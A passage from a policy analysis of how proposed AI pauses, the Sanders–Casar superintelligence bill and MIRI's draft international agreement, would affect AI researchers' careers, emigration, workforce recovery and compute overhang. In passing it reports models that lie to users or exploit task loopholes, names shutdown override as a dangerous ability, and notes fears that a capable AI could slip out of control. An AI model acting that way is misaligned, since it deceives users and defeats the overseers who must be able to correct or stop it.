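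Many more jobs would be at risk if courts read the bill broadly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have said that today's models can automate such research. On this reading, companies would have to switch off their best models, and people who maintain them or build products on them would lose work along with those who train them.

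The bill's wording and the sponsors' own description support the broadest reading, which the Reason article stresses because Reason is a libertarian magazine and the article opposes the bill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court could reasonably call that "greatly" accelerating research.

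The ban on possession could affect safety researchers, who need to run a dangerous model to study it, depending on what exceptions the law or the department allowed. The department would also create safety jobs, because it would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could commit a crime by ignoring a serious risk that a system would acquire a banned trait. Cautious people might then avoid legal projects that resemble banned ones, as some stem cell scientists did when the rules for their field were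 uncertain.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when it was introduced. Casar has since proposed a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it in the new Congress. Such a law could leave most training and products alone and would mainly affect people who automate research inside AI companies. It might be hard to draft, because AI researchers now routinely use AI to write code and run experiments.

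### MIRI's rules on people

MIRI's agreement would end more research careers than the American bill because it restricts ideas as well as computing. Countries that joined would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods.

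Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to move it to a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory has about that much, so some academics would face the same controls as companies.

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chip designs, better ways to make the chips, and methods for training AI outside monitored facilities. An international body would classify each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, and work on controlled topics could continue under supervision.

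Governments would have to prevent people from doing banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A professor could not give a doctoral student a banned problem, and a university in another member country could not take the student on to work on it instead. Scher and colleagues wanted this list of activities to cover work split across borders, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third.

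The body could move the line between permitted, controlled and banned research as technology changed. Researchers could ask which category their project fell into, but the answer might not hold for the length of a doctorate. The agreement also has no fixed end date. Its members would review it every three years, and a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. A student would find it hard to predict whether the skills used in banned research would be useful again during their career.

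Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars would stay legal. Most people in the chip industry could also keep their jobs, because factories could go on making existing designs under monitoring. Scher and colleagues count nearly 900,000 employees at the main hardware companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers.

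Article IX deals with checking that people obey. Each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near restricted topics, told them where the limits were and punished violations. Anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. The agreement also lists ways for other countries to check:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or were working in neighbouring areas. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.
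- Inspectors could monitor where these people worked.
- The US and China could station auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research.

Monitoring would therefore continue after people left the field. An engineer who left OpenAI for a hospital might still have to account for the new job years later. Researchers who reported a violation would be protected from dismissal and could get asylum for themselves and their families. Penalties for deliberate violations could be severe, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts to build superintelligence.

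The agreement would create jobs too. Governments would need people to track chips, inspect training runs and develop better ways of verifying what a computer is doing. They would also have a strong reason to pay for safety research, since one proposed condition for lifting the restrictions is a safety field with years of proven success. Training enough people to build such a field might take a decade or more.

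### Paying scientists to do something else

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement could leave technical experts unemployed, and they want incentives as well as penalties. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of a US programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually part-time while they kept posts at their old institutes.

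Some of the best evidence on how small grants affected Soviet scientists' careers comes from a different programme, which George Soros financed in the early 1990s. It gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists, whether or not they had worked on weapons. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists who just met the programme's publication requirement with similar ones who just missed it. The grants more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cut-off published, and made them more likely to stay in science.

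Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) to examine the danger that weapons experts would sell their skills. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing, but this is weaker evidence than Ganguli's because those scientists may have been friendlier to the West before they won the grants. The survey also measured willingness to move, not actual moves.

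Part-time grants don't guarantee that recipients give up their old work. In 1999, US government auditors found that some scientists funded by a related US programme were still working on Russian weapons. This may be one reason to monitor former AI researchers' employment as well as paying them.

Money would probably change AI researchers' behaviour less than it changed Soviet scientists'. A $500 grant mattered in the early 1990s because Soviet scientists' pay had collapsed, whereas most frontier AI researchers would have other well-paid options. But so few people build frontier AI that governments could afford generous offers. Paying all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Such grants would be most useful for keeping people in safety research who might otherwise leave AI altogether.

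### Is it enough to stop the training runs?

MIRI wants to move people out of capabilities research because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵) after five years. That is below the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins, so anyone could legally train it without telling the inspectors.

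A single idea can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take about two years. And researchers might find an entirely different approach that needs few chips.

The calculation assumes that researchers would keep improving algorithms at the old rate, but they achieved that rate while companies were giving them more and more computing power for experiments. A halt to large runs would make it harder to find out which ideas work at scale, so progress should slow even without a research ban. It probably wouldn't stop, because researchers can test many ideas on small models. Banning only large training runs might therefore be enough for a pause of a year or two, but it looks weak for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

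Newer models strengthen the case for restricting algorithms, but they also make algorithms harder to restrict by watching people. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. METR's estimate suggests that this has changed. If a few people with many AI agents can do work that once took a large team, interviews with former researchers will miss more of it. Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were used for, which the drafters expected to be more invasive than monitoring training. People who run existing models would then have less freedom than the original draft implied.

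### Safety research without stronger models

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would harm the safety research it was meant to help. In Belrose's view, safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on real models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already make do what people wanted fairly well.

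Belrose points to the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. She considers much of that work, including MIRI's, a failure, and expects a pause to bring back the same conditions. She also predicts that governments would require approval for safety projects that might make AI more capable, which would slow those projects down.

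The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak, because a pause would not take away existing models unless it also banned possessing them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded to the general point in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) by arguing that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models of the day. That is much truer now, because current models can carry out long projects and find security flaws, so researchers can directly study dangerous behaviour that they could only speculate about in 2019.

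Existing models also have plenty of unsolved problems. Scher and colleagues point out that models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in a task, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. A pause might make some of this research easier for universities. A doctoral student who starts studying a frontier model today will probably find it obsolete before finishing, but during a pause the model would still be among the best.

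Belrose's argument becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder safety problems to appear only in more capable systems, so researchers would eventually run short of new things to learn from a fixed set of models. Demand for safety researchers could rise early in a pause and fall later. MIRI accepts this drawback because it thinks building those stronger systems is too dangerous. It also doubts that companies could safely hand the research to AI, since an AI good enough to solve the hardest problems might itself be out of control.

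Stronger models would therefore help researchers more if each generation shows new dangers in a mild form. Researchers could then learn from each one, and a long pause would deprive them of evidence. If the dangers first appear in a system too powerful to correct, better experiments beforehand would help much less. The evidence so far comes mostly from systems that people could still correct, so it can't settle which of these will happen.

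Belrose also argues that safety and capabilities research are almost inseparable. This should make it easier for displaced capabilities researchers to move into safety, but it also makes it much harder to write a law that bans one and allows the other. For example, a better way to see what a model is computing could help researchers both detect deception and make the model more efficient. Under MIRI's agreement, officials would have to decide whether such a project could go ahead.

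### Who would stay in AI development?

Karnofsky would have preferred a worldwide pause on work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, including work on new algorithms and on hardware for large training runs. People could still have worked on narrow applications or on making models harder to misuse. But he worried that campaigning for this would produce a partial pause that depended on an "honor system". People concerned about AI might then give up AI development altogether while less concerned people raced ahead.

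For example, suppose that the leading companies employ 4,500 capabilities researchers and 500 safety researchers, or nine to one (these numbers are invented). A vague and poorly enforced law leads 20 per cent of the capabilities researchers to leave, and 60 per cent of the safety researchers, who tend to be more worried. The companies now have 3,600 capabilities researchers and 200 safety researchers, or 18 to one. Capabilities research has slowed, but safety research has slowed more.

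If the 1,200 people who left all did safety research somewhere else, the overall balance would be better, at 1,400 safety researchers to 3,600 capabilities researchers. But most of the safety researchers would be outside the companies building the strongest systems and might not have access to those systems. Safety researchers also have less reason to leave than the example assumes, because a pause on capabilities wouldn't forbid their work. Some would stay because they distrusted their employer.

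The same problem arises between companies. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* notes that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a six-month pause. If their rivals ignored the pause, ambitious researchers might join them to continue their work. The biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 largely avoided this problem, but they were a small academic community with little money at stake.

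Strict enforcement would make worried and unworried researchers behave more alike. Large training runs need huge data centres, so a government can stop them by controlling a few companies, whatever the staff think. Small experiments on algorithms are much easier to hide, so a ban on them would depend more on researchers' consciences. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and have a job, and that even limits on funding and publication would therefore discourage many of them. The threat of 20 years in prison would presumably discourage more, but it might also leave secret projects to the people least troubled by the risks.

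Karnofsky thought a lasting moratorium passed by Congress, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the distinction makes sense for careers, because a worried researcher who gives up a job over a short-lived order may be replaced by someone less worried before it ends.

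Belrose expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join labs in countries that don't pause, which would leave a more cautious group in the country that does. Karnofsky is concerned about who continues to build AI, wherever they are. Both could be right, because the cautious researchers who stayed might no longer work on frontier systems.

Some of the people who would be most willing to stop already work at the leading companies. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly support the American bill. If it became law but the government hardly enforced it, they would probably be among the first to comply.

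## Would researchers move to countries that did not pause?

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would simply drive AI researchers abroad, where they would carry on as before. This leakage argument has four premises:

1. At least one country that can support frontier AI research stays outside the pause.
2. Researchers from the pausing countries are willing to work there.
3. Governments let them, or can't stop them.
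4. They can do comparable work once they arrive.

Little work would move unless all four conditions were true. They probably would be, to some extent, if the United States paused alone, though China's own researchers would matter far more than any researchers who moved there. If the United States and China paused together and controlled the supply of chips, researchers who moved elsewhere would struggle to train large models for at least the first few years.

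### Who would stay outside?

Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide pause is very unlikely, because any country could gain a large economic and military advantage by refusing to join or by cheating. Governments outside the pause would also have a reason to invest more in AI, hoping to overtake the countries that had stopped.

If only the US paused, China would be the obvious place for the work to continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither estimate depends on researchers emigrating,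 but any who did would shorten these times.

### How far top scientists move for money

Studies of tax give the best estimates of how readily top researchers move. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They focused on "superstars", the top 1 per cent of inventors as ranked by how many patents they had and how often those patents were cited. To separate the effect of tax from other changes in a country, they compared superstars with less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to pay the top rate.

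"Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors" estimates how the number of superstar inventors in a country changes with the share of income that top earners keep after tax. The elasticity is about 0.03 for superstars in their home country and about 1 for foreign superstars. If a country cut its top tax rate from 60 to 50 per cent, top earners would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40. By these estimates, the country would then have 1 per cent more of its own superstars and 26 per cent more foreign ones. Most inventors never leave home, so even a noticeable number of extra departures is a small percentage of the home group.

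American superstars are unusually unlikely to leave their own country. Their elasticity was only 0.003, compared with 0.37 in Britain and 0.31 in Canada. But foreign superstars in the US responded to taxes nearly as much as those elsewhere. After Congress cut the top tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent in 1986, the number of foreign superstars in the US grew by 16.4 per cent a year, up from 6.8 per cent. The growth rate for less exceptional foreign inventors hardly changed.

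Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied moves within the US, where nobody needs a visa or a new language. They tested whether scientists in the top 5 per cent by number of patents moved more between two states after the difference in taxes changed. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 per cent relative to another, the net flow of these scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8 per cent. The total number of these scientists in the state then grew by 0.4 per cent a year until relative taxes changed again.

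The response was small in the first year and grew over time, presumably because people and companies need time to relocate. A six-month pause might therefore end before many researchers had moved, while a pause of several years would give them time to find jobs and move their families. Star scientists are also unusually mobile. Moretti and Wilson report that 6.5 per cent of them changed state in 2006, compared with 1.7 per cent of American adults.

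These elasticities allow a rough estimate for AI. Suppose a US pause moves 1,000 researchers from jobs paying $800,000 to jobs paying $600,000, a 25 per cent cut, and half of them are foreign. The US elasticities imply a loss of about 120 foreign researchers (500 × 0.97 × 0.25) and less than one American (500 × 0.003 × 0.25), or about 12 per cent of the total. However, some of the 120 would be people who never came to the US, and others would leave AI research or go to a country that had also paused.

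### A ban on work is not a tax on pay

Researchers who mainly want money might have less reason to emigrate under a ban than under a heavy tax, because a ban may hardly change their pay if their employer has other projects. Those who mainly want to build the most capable AI would have much more reason to leave under a ban, because a tax would let them continue that work at home, while a ban would rule it out at any salary.

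Moretti and Wilson found that academic scientists, unlike those in companies, did not move in response to personal taxes, possibly because they care more about colleagues and prestige. They might react strongly to a ban on their research for the same reason. Most American stem cell scientists stayed in the country, but they could still do the restricted work there with private money.

A ban can also deter people in ways that a tax can't. A company can treat a tax as a cost of doing business, but the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the proposed American law, and prison for individuals. Some researchers would also stop because they agreed with the ban. Because these effects work in different directions, the tax studies can't give a reliable figure for a ban. They do suggest that foreign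 researchers would be much more likely to leave than Americans.

Employers could make moving easier. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax differences than other inventors did. An AI company with a laboratory in a country that had not paused could transfer a whole team there, so researchers might leave mainly because their companies moved them.

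### Could governments stop them?

A country that wanted to overtake the US would probably be glad to give American AI researchers visas, so the main obstacle to moving would be the US government. Strict exit controls work. Before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its inventors could hardly emigrate, and the number of top inventors with Russian names in other countries showed no clear relation to tax rates. After 1991, they responded to taxes about as much as other top foreign inventors did, with an elasticity of 1.15. Few democracies would be willing to stop their scientists from leaving. China already has exit controls, but they are milder than the Soviet Union's were.

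Governments can also apply a ban to people working abroad. In October 2022 the US barred "US persons" from helping to develop or make advanced chips in China without a licence. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, reported that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives, who might have to choose between their citizenship and their job. Mezha.Media cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 43 American citizens among the top executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Almost all had spent years in Silicon Valley.

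Many people seem to have obeyed at once. Semiconductor Digest described a wave of resignations within days, some by senior managers. According to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor*, the memory chip maker YMTC asked employees with US citizenship or green cards to leave. Some Chinese-Americans reportedly had to give up their citizenship to stay in the industry. The US later let some Americans continue working for Chinese chip companies. There seems to be no full count of how many people resigned, stayed or changed nationality.

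The rule covers American citizens and green card holders anywhere, but it covers other foreigners only while they live in the US. A Chinese researcher on a work visa could escape it by going home. If the US applied the same rule to AI, the rule would be least effective on foreign researchers, who are also the most likely to move.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, people who did banned research would risk arrest even if they had moved to a country outside the agreement. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for other countries to hire them. The threat of arrest would be weaker against researchers who never intended to return, provided their new country refused to extradite them.

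Belrose points out that researchers might not need to emigrate. They could work remotely for a foreign laboratory, or run an illegal one in their own country using rented computers abroad. Visas and exit controls would not prevent this. A government would have to ban the work wherever the computers were, and then find the people doing it.

### Chips, colleagues and money

A researcher who used to train models on tens of thousands of chips can't do the same job in a country that has only a few hundred. This is the main reason MIRI thinks a pause could work without every country joining. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and three American and South Korean companies supply most of the memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that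 if these countries and China agreed not to supply outsiders, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

These controls would be much less effective if the US paused alone. China makes some AI chips, though it has struggled to reproduce the most difficult steps, and it already has large companies with data centres and experienced staff. An American who joined one of these companies could probably do useful work within months. In a country without a frontier laboratory, newcomers would first have to raise money and build a data centre. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. Builders could match these times only if they could get the chips.

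Researchers also depend on their colleagues, because much of the skill of training a large model is tacit knowledge that a team shares. A researcher who moves alone may become far less productive, while a team of 30 that moves together might lose little productivity.

Researchers who work on algorithms need fewer chips and could be productive almost anywhere. MIRI accepts that these researchers' discoveries could eventually cancel out the advantage of the countries controlling the chips, but expects this to take many years.

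Better hardware would also weaken the controls. Belrose expects most pauses to leave hardware research alone, in which case the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years and be 16 times greater after ten. MIRI's agreement would ban better AI chip designs for this reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause by the US and China in which both countries' computing power keeps growing while the frontier does not advance. In one example, a country that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need less than six after two years. The departure of even a few researchers would therefore become more dangerous the longer a pause lasted.

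### How much work would continue?

If 10 per cent of a country's researchers move abroad and are half as productive there, 5 per cent of the country's former research effort continues. Doubling either figure would double that share.

| Share who move | A quarter as productive | Half as productive | Equally productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

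This leaves out researchers who already live in countries that don't pause. As an invented example, suppose the world has 1,650 equally productive frontier researchers: 1,000 in the US, 600 in China and 50 elsewhere. In both cases below, 10 per cent of those in pausing countries move and are half as productive afterwards.

| Effort, in full-time researchers | US pauses alone | US and China pause |
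|---|---|---|
| People already outside the pause | 650 | 50 |
| People who move | 50 | 80 |
| Total that continues | 700 | 130 |
| Share of the former world total | 42% | 8% |

If the US pauses alone, emigration hardly changes the result, because 39 per cent of the world's effort would continue even if no American researchers left. If both countries pause, far less work continues, but researchers who moved do most of it. Preventing emigration therefore matters most in a joint pause, which also has the best chance of working.

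Chip controls would make everyone outside the pause less productive, not just the newcomers. If productivity fell to a tenth of its former level, the 210 people outside a joint pause would do the work of 21, or just over 1 per cent of the former total.

The example treats researchers as interchangeable, which could understate the effect of those who leave. MIRI warns that even a few people able to advance frontier AI could greatly strengthen a foreign project. Newcomers can also teach their new colleagues. If those who left the US made the 650 people already outside it 10 per cent more productive, that would add 65 to the total, more than the 50 they contribute themselves. But they might add less than the table suggests if they had to share scarce chips with the researchers already there.

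### Where Belrose and MIRI disagree

Belrose accepts all four premises for the kind of pause governments are likely to adopt. Under such a pause, Belrose expects research to move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret at home, and AI to keep improving abroad, though somewhat more slowly.

MIRI agrees that a pause by the US alone would probably fail, and it treats the emigration of researchers as a real danger. Its reply concerns a pause led by the US and China. It accepts that some countries might not join and that some researchers would want to move to them. But it argues that its proposed rules would still apply to researchers who moved abroad and, more importantly, that they would find too few chips there.

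The two sides therefore disagree less about researchers than about whether enough governments would join a pause. Belrose doubts they ever would, while MIRI thinks the US and China could bring in most other countries through trade, access to computing power and, if necessary, sanctions. MIRI's account of the chip supply makes it plausible that such a coalition, if it formed, could hold back large training runs for several years.

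MIRI cites the pressure on North Korea and Iran as a model for dealing with countries that refuse to cooperate. Sanctions and sabotage have made both countries' nuclear programs slower and more expensive, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

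## How quickly could the supply of researchers recover after a pause?

A pause could shrink the workforce even if no researchers moved abroad, because researchers could take other jobs at home and students could choose other subjects. Most researchers would probably still be available after a six-month pause, but the losses from a pause of several years could last a decade or more if the field relied on newly trained people to replace those who left. Progress in AI might recover much sooner than the number of researchers, because chips and ideas could build up during the pause and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

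### A simple model of the workforce

The number of researchers next year is this year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who enter. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers, and each year 5 per cent leave and 500 people enter, so the number stays at 10,000. That total is realistic, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. The other figures are invented for illustration, so the model is not a forecast.

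Now suppose a pause raises the leaving rate to 15 per cent and cuts entry to 100 a year. In the first year 1,500 people leave and 100 enter, so 8,600 remain. The number falls to 7,410 after two years and about 6,400 after three.

A third of the 3,900 researchers who leave over three years would have left anyway, at the normal rate of 5 per cent. The other 2,600 leave because of the pause. If half of them return when the pause ends, about 7,700 researchers are available.

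| Length of pause | Six months | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers remaining | 9,300 | 6,400 | 2,500 |
| Available if half of those driven out return | 9,550 | 7,700 | 5,300 |
| Remaining if only the leaving rate changes | 9,500 | 7,400 | 4,600 |
| Remaining if only entry changes | 9,800 | 8,900 | 6,800 |

The figure of 5,300 is on the high side, because after ten years many of those who left would have retired or settled into other careers. The longer pauses are worth considering because some supporters now want a pause of much more than six months. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown.

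The assumed leaving rate matters most. By itself, it shrinks the field by 2,600 people in three years, compared with 1,100 for the fall in entry, because the field has 20 times as many members as it gains in a normal year.

For a six-month pause, a leaving rate of 15 per cent looks reasonable. At that rate, the pause would drive out 50 of every 1,000 researchers, which is within the range Tham and colleagues found for short funding gaps. Those gaps pushed about 30 of every 1,000 laboratory staff, and 60 of every 1,000 trainees, out of US employment. There is no comparable evidence for a three-year halt. The rate might fall once the people most inclined to leave had gone, or rise as the others lost hope.

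Employers could also keep the departure rate down. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that a company pausing on its own should move its staff to safety research and product work instead of dismissing them. If only 7 per cent left each year, about 8,300 researchers would remain after three years, even with so few entrants. A company that kept its staff could also move them back to frontier work in a day.

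### Waiting for new doctorates

If 500 people a year start entering the field again as soon as a three-year pause ends, they do little more than replace the researchers who normally leave. If no former researchers return, the gap of 3,600 shrinks by only 5 per cent a year, and half of it remains after 13 years. To get back to 10,000 researchers in five years, the field would need about 1,100 entrants a year.

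Doctoral training adds a second dip in the workforce. Suppose that every entrant needs a six-year doctorate and that only a fifth as many students as usual start one during the pause. For the first three years after the pause, the new graduates are people who started before it, so entry is normal and the workforce grows to 6,900. Then the small cohorts from the pause begin to graduate, and six years after the pause the workforce is down to 6,200, slightly below its level when the pause ended.

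Real recovery should be faster, because many AI researchers have no doctorate and companies recruit from neighbouring fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The figures include non-researchers, but universities could not have trained new staff nearly that fast. The companies evidently hired many people who already had useful skills, and could do so again. Nuclear engineering, which relied much more on graduates of its own degree programmes, took about ten years to rebuild most of its enrolment.

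The same growth also increases the loss from a pause. The model compares the workforce with a constant 10,000, but if the number of researchers would otherwise have doubled every year, it would have reached 80,000 after three years. A field that returned to 10,000 would still be missing that growth. It might also overshoot later, since high pay during a shortage can start a cobweb cycle.

### What head counts miss

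The model counts all researchers equally, but losing 50 people who have run the largest training projects would do far more damage than losing 50 recent recruits. It also doesn't account for the tacit knowledge lost when a team breaks up, or for who leaves first. People with the best offers elsewhere may go early, but so may junior staff on temporary contracts, whose absence would do little harm until the senior staff retired.

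Skills fade during a career break too. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) measured this among Greek teachers. Less able people tend to spend longer out of work, which normally makes the effect of a break hard to isolate, but Greece's system for assigning teachers to posts made the length of their wait partly random. An extra year out of formal employment lowered a teacher's students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. From this, the paper estimates that skills fade by 4.3 per cent a year, while a year of experience adds 6.8 per cent.

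At that rate, an AI researcher would lose about 12 per cent of their skill in three years away and 36 per cent in ten. In the three-year example, those who return have been away for about a year and a half on average, so they have lost roughly 7 per cent. Across 1,300 returners, that is equivalent to losing about 90 researchers, far fewer than the 1,300 who never return.

Teaching is an imperfect guide to AI research because school subjects change slowly. An AI researcher who takes a break in normal times has to learn new methods as well as refresh old skills. That difference would matter less during a pause, when the field would hardly advance.

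The share who return matters more, and nobody seems to have measured it for scientists who leave research. In the biomedical laboratories with funding gaps, the rise in people without US jobs lasted at least five years, which suggests that few came back. But those laboratories could not offer large pay rises, whereas AI companies probably would after a pause. The assumption that half would return is therefore only a guess. Each extra tenth of the displaced researchers who return after three years adds 260 people.

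### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that builds up during a pause and is available to developers as soon as it ends. Chips are the usual example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI progress on the assumptions that installed computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing devoted to research doubles the pace. If computing power kept growing at that rate through a three-year pause, there would be 64 times as much at the end, and progress could resume at eight times its old pace. After a six-month pause, the pace would be 1.4 times the old one.

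The result depends heavily on whether companies keep buying chips they can't use for frontier training. If computing power doubled only every two years, a three-year pause would end with 2.8 times as much as it began with, and the pace would be 1.7 times the old one. A ban on better chip designs, as in MIRI's proposal, would reduce the overhang further.

Ideas could build up too, though perhaps more slowly than usual. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the main training run by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year for small models. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of about 16 and 3.4. Researchers confined to small models might therefore miss many of the ideas that help only large ones.

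People who still want to enter AI research after a pause are a third kind of overhang. In the model, a three-year pause keeps 1,200 people from entering the field. If half of them still want to enter, and can start at once because they learned suitable skills in mathematics or software, the number of available researchers rises from 7,700 to 8,300.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the pace of AI progress, argued in 2023 that overhang could make a temporary pause hard to end. The longer the pause lasted, the more AI abilities would jump when companies could use all their chips again. Governments would see the jump coming, so they might keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. Barnett cited Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years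 at 10 to 50 per cent.

If Barnett is right, overhang would also harm the supply of researchers, because students would distrust any official end date and a three-year pause could become the ten-year case in the table. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of an extremely long halt, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would be permanent, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would last ten years, which is long enough to lose most of the workforce in the model.

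Other critics doubt that progress would jump at all after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of overhang. The closest is the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. During that time, aircraft makers developed the jet engine. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the pre-war trend.

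The article suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, a ban on the main use of chips would slow improvements to them, and investors and staff lose interest. Capital might return quickly after a ban, but people who had built careers elsewhere would take longer to recruit.

History is a weak guide here because countries have seldom paused a technology of great strategic importance. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The reader estimated that the US Navy's aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, after years of restricted shipbuilding. Others attributed the growth to the war. The fleet data are too poor to settle the matter.

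AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple views of what happens after a pause. In one, AI catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays progress by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between, because companies learn from each generation of models how to train the next. A company that had never trained a model of intermediate size would probably waste some of its new computing power when training a much larger one.

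If chip production continues, progress after the pause would probably be faster than before for a while, though AI would still be behind where it would have been without the pause.

### Are people or computing power the tighter limit?

A shortage of researchers matters less if companies can make up for it with more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether they can, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how much each company changed its ratio of computing power to staff when chips became cheaper relative to pay. A large response would mean that chips can replace researchers fairly easily, while one near zero would mean that research needs the two in fixed proportions.

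The two models gave different estimates. In the basic model, the ratio of computing to researchers rose by 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing. The second model counts experiments close to the size of the latest frontier model, on the theory that larger models need larger experiments, and its estimate was about zero.

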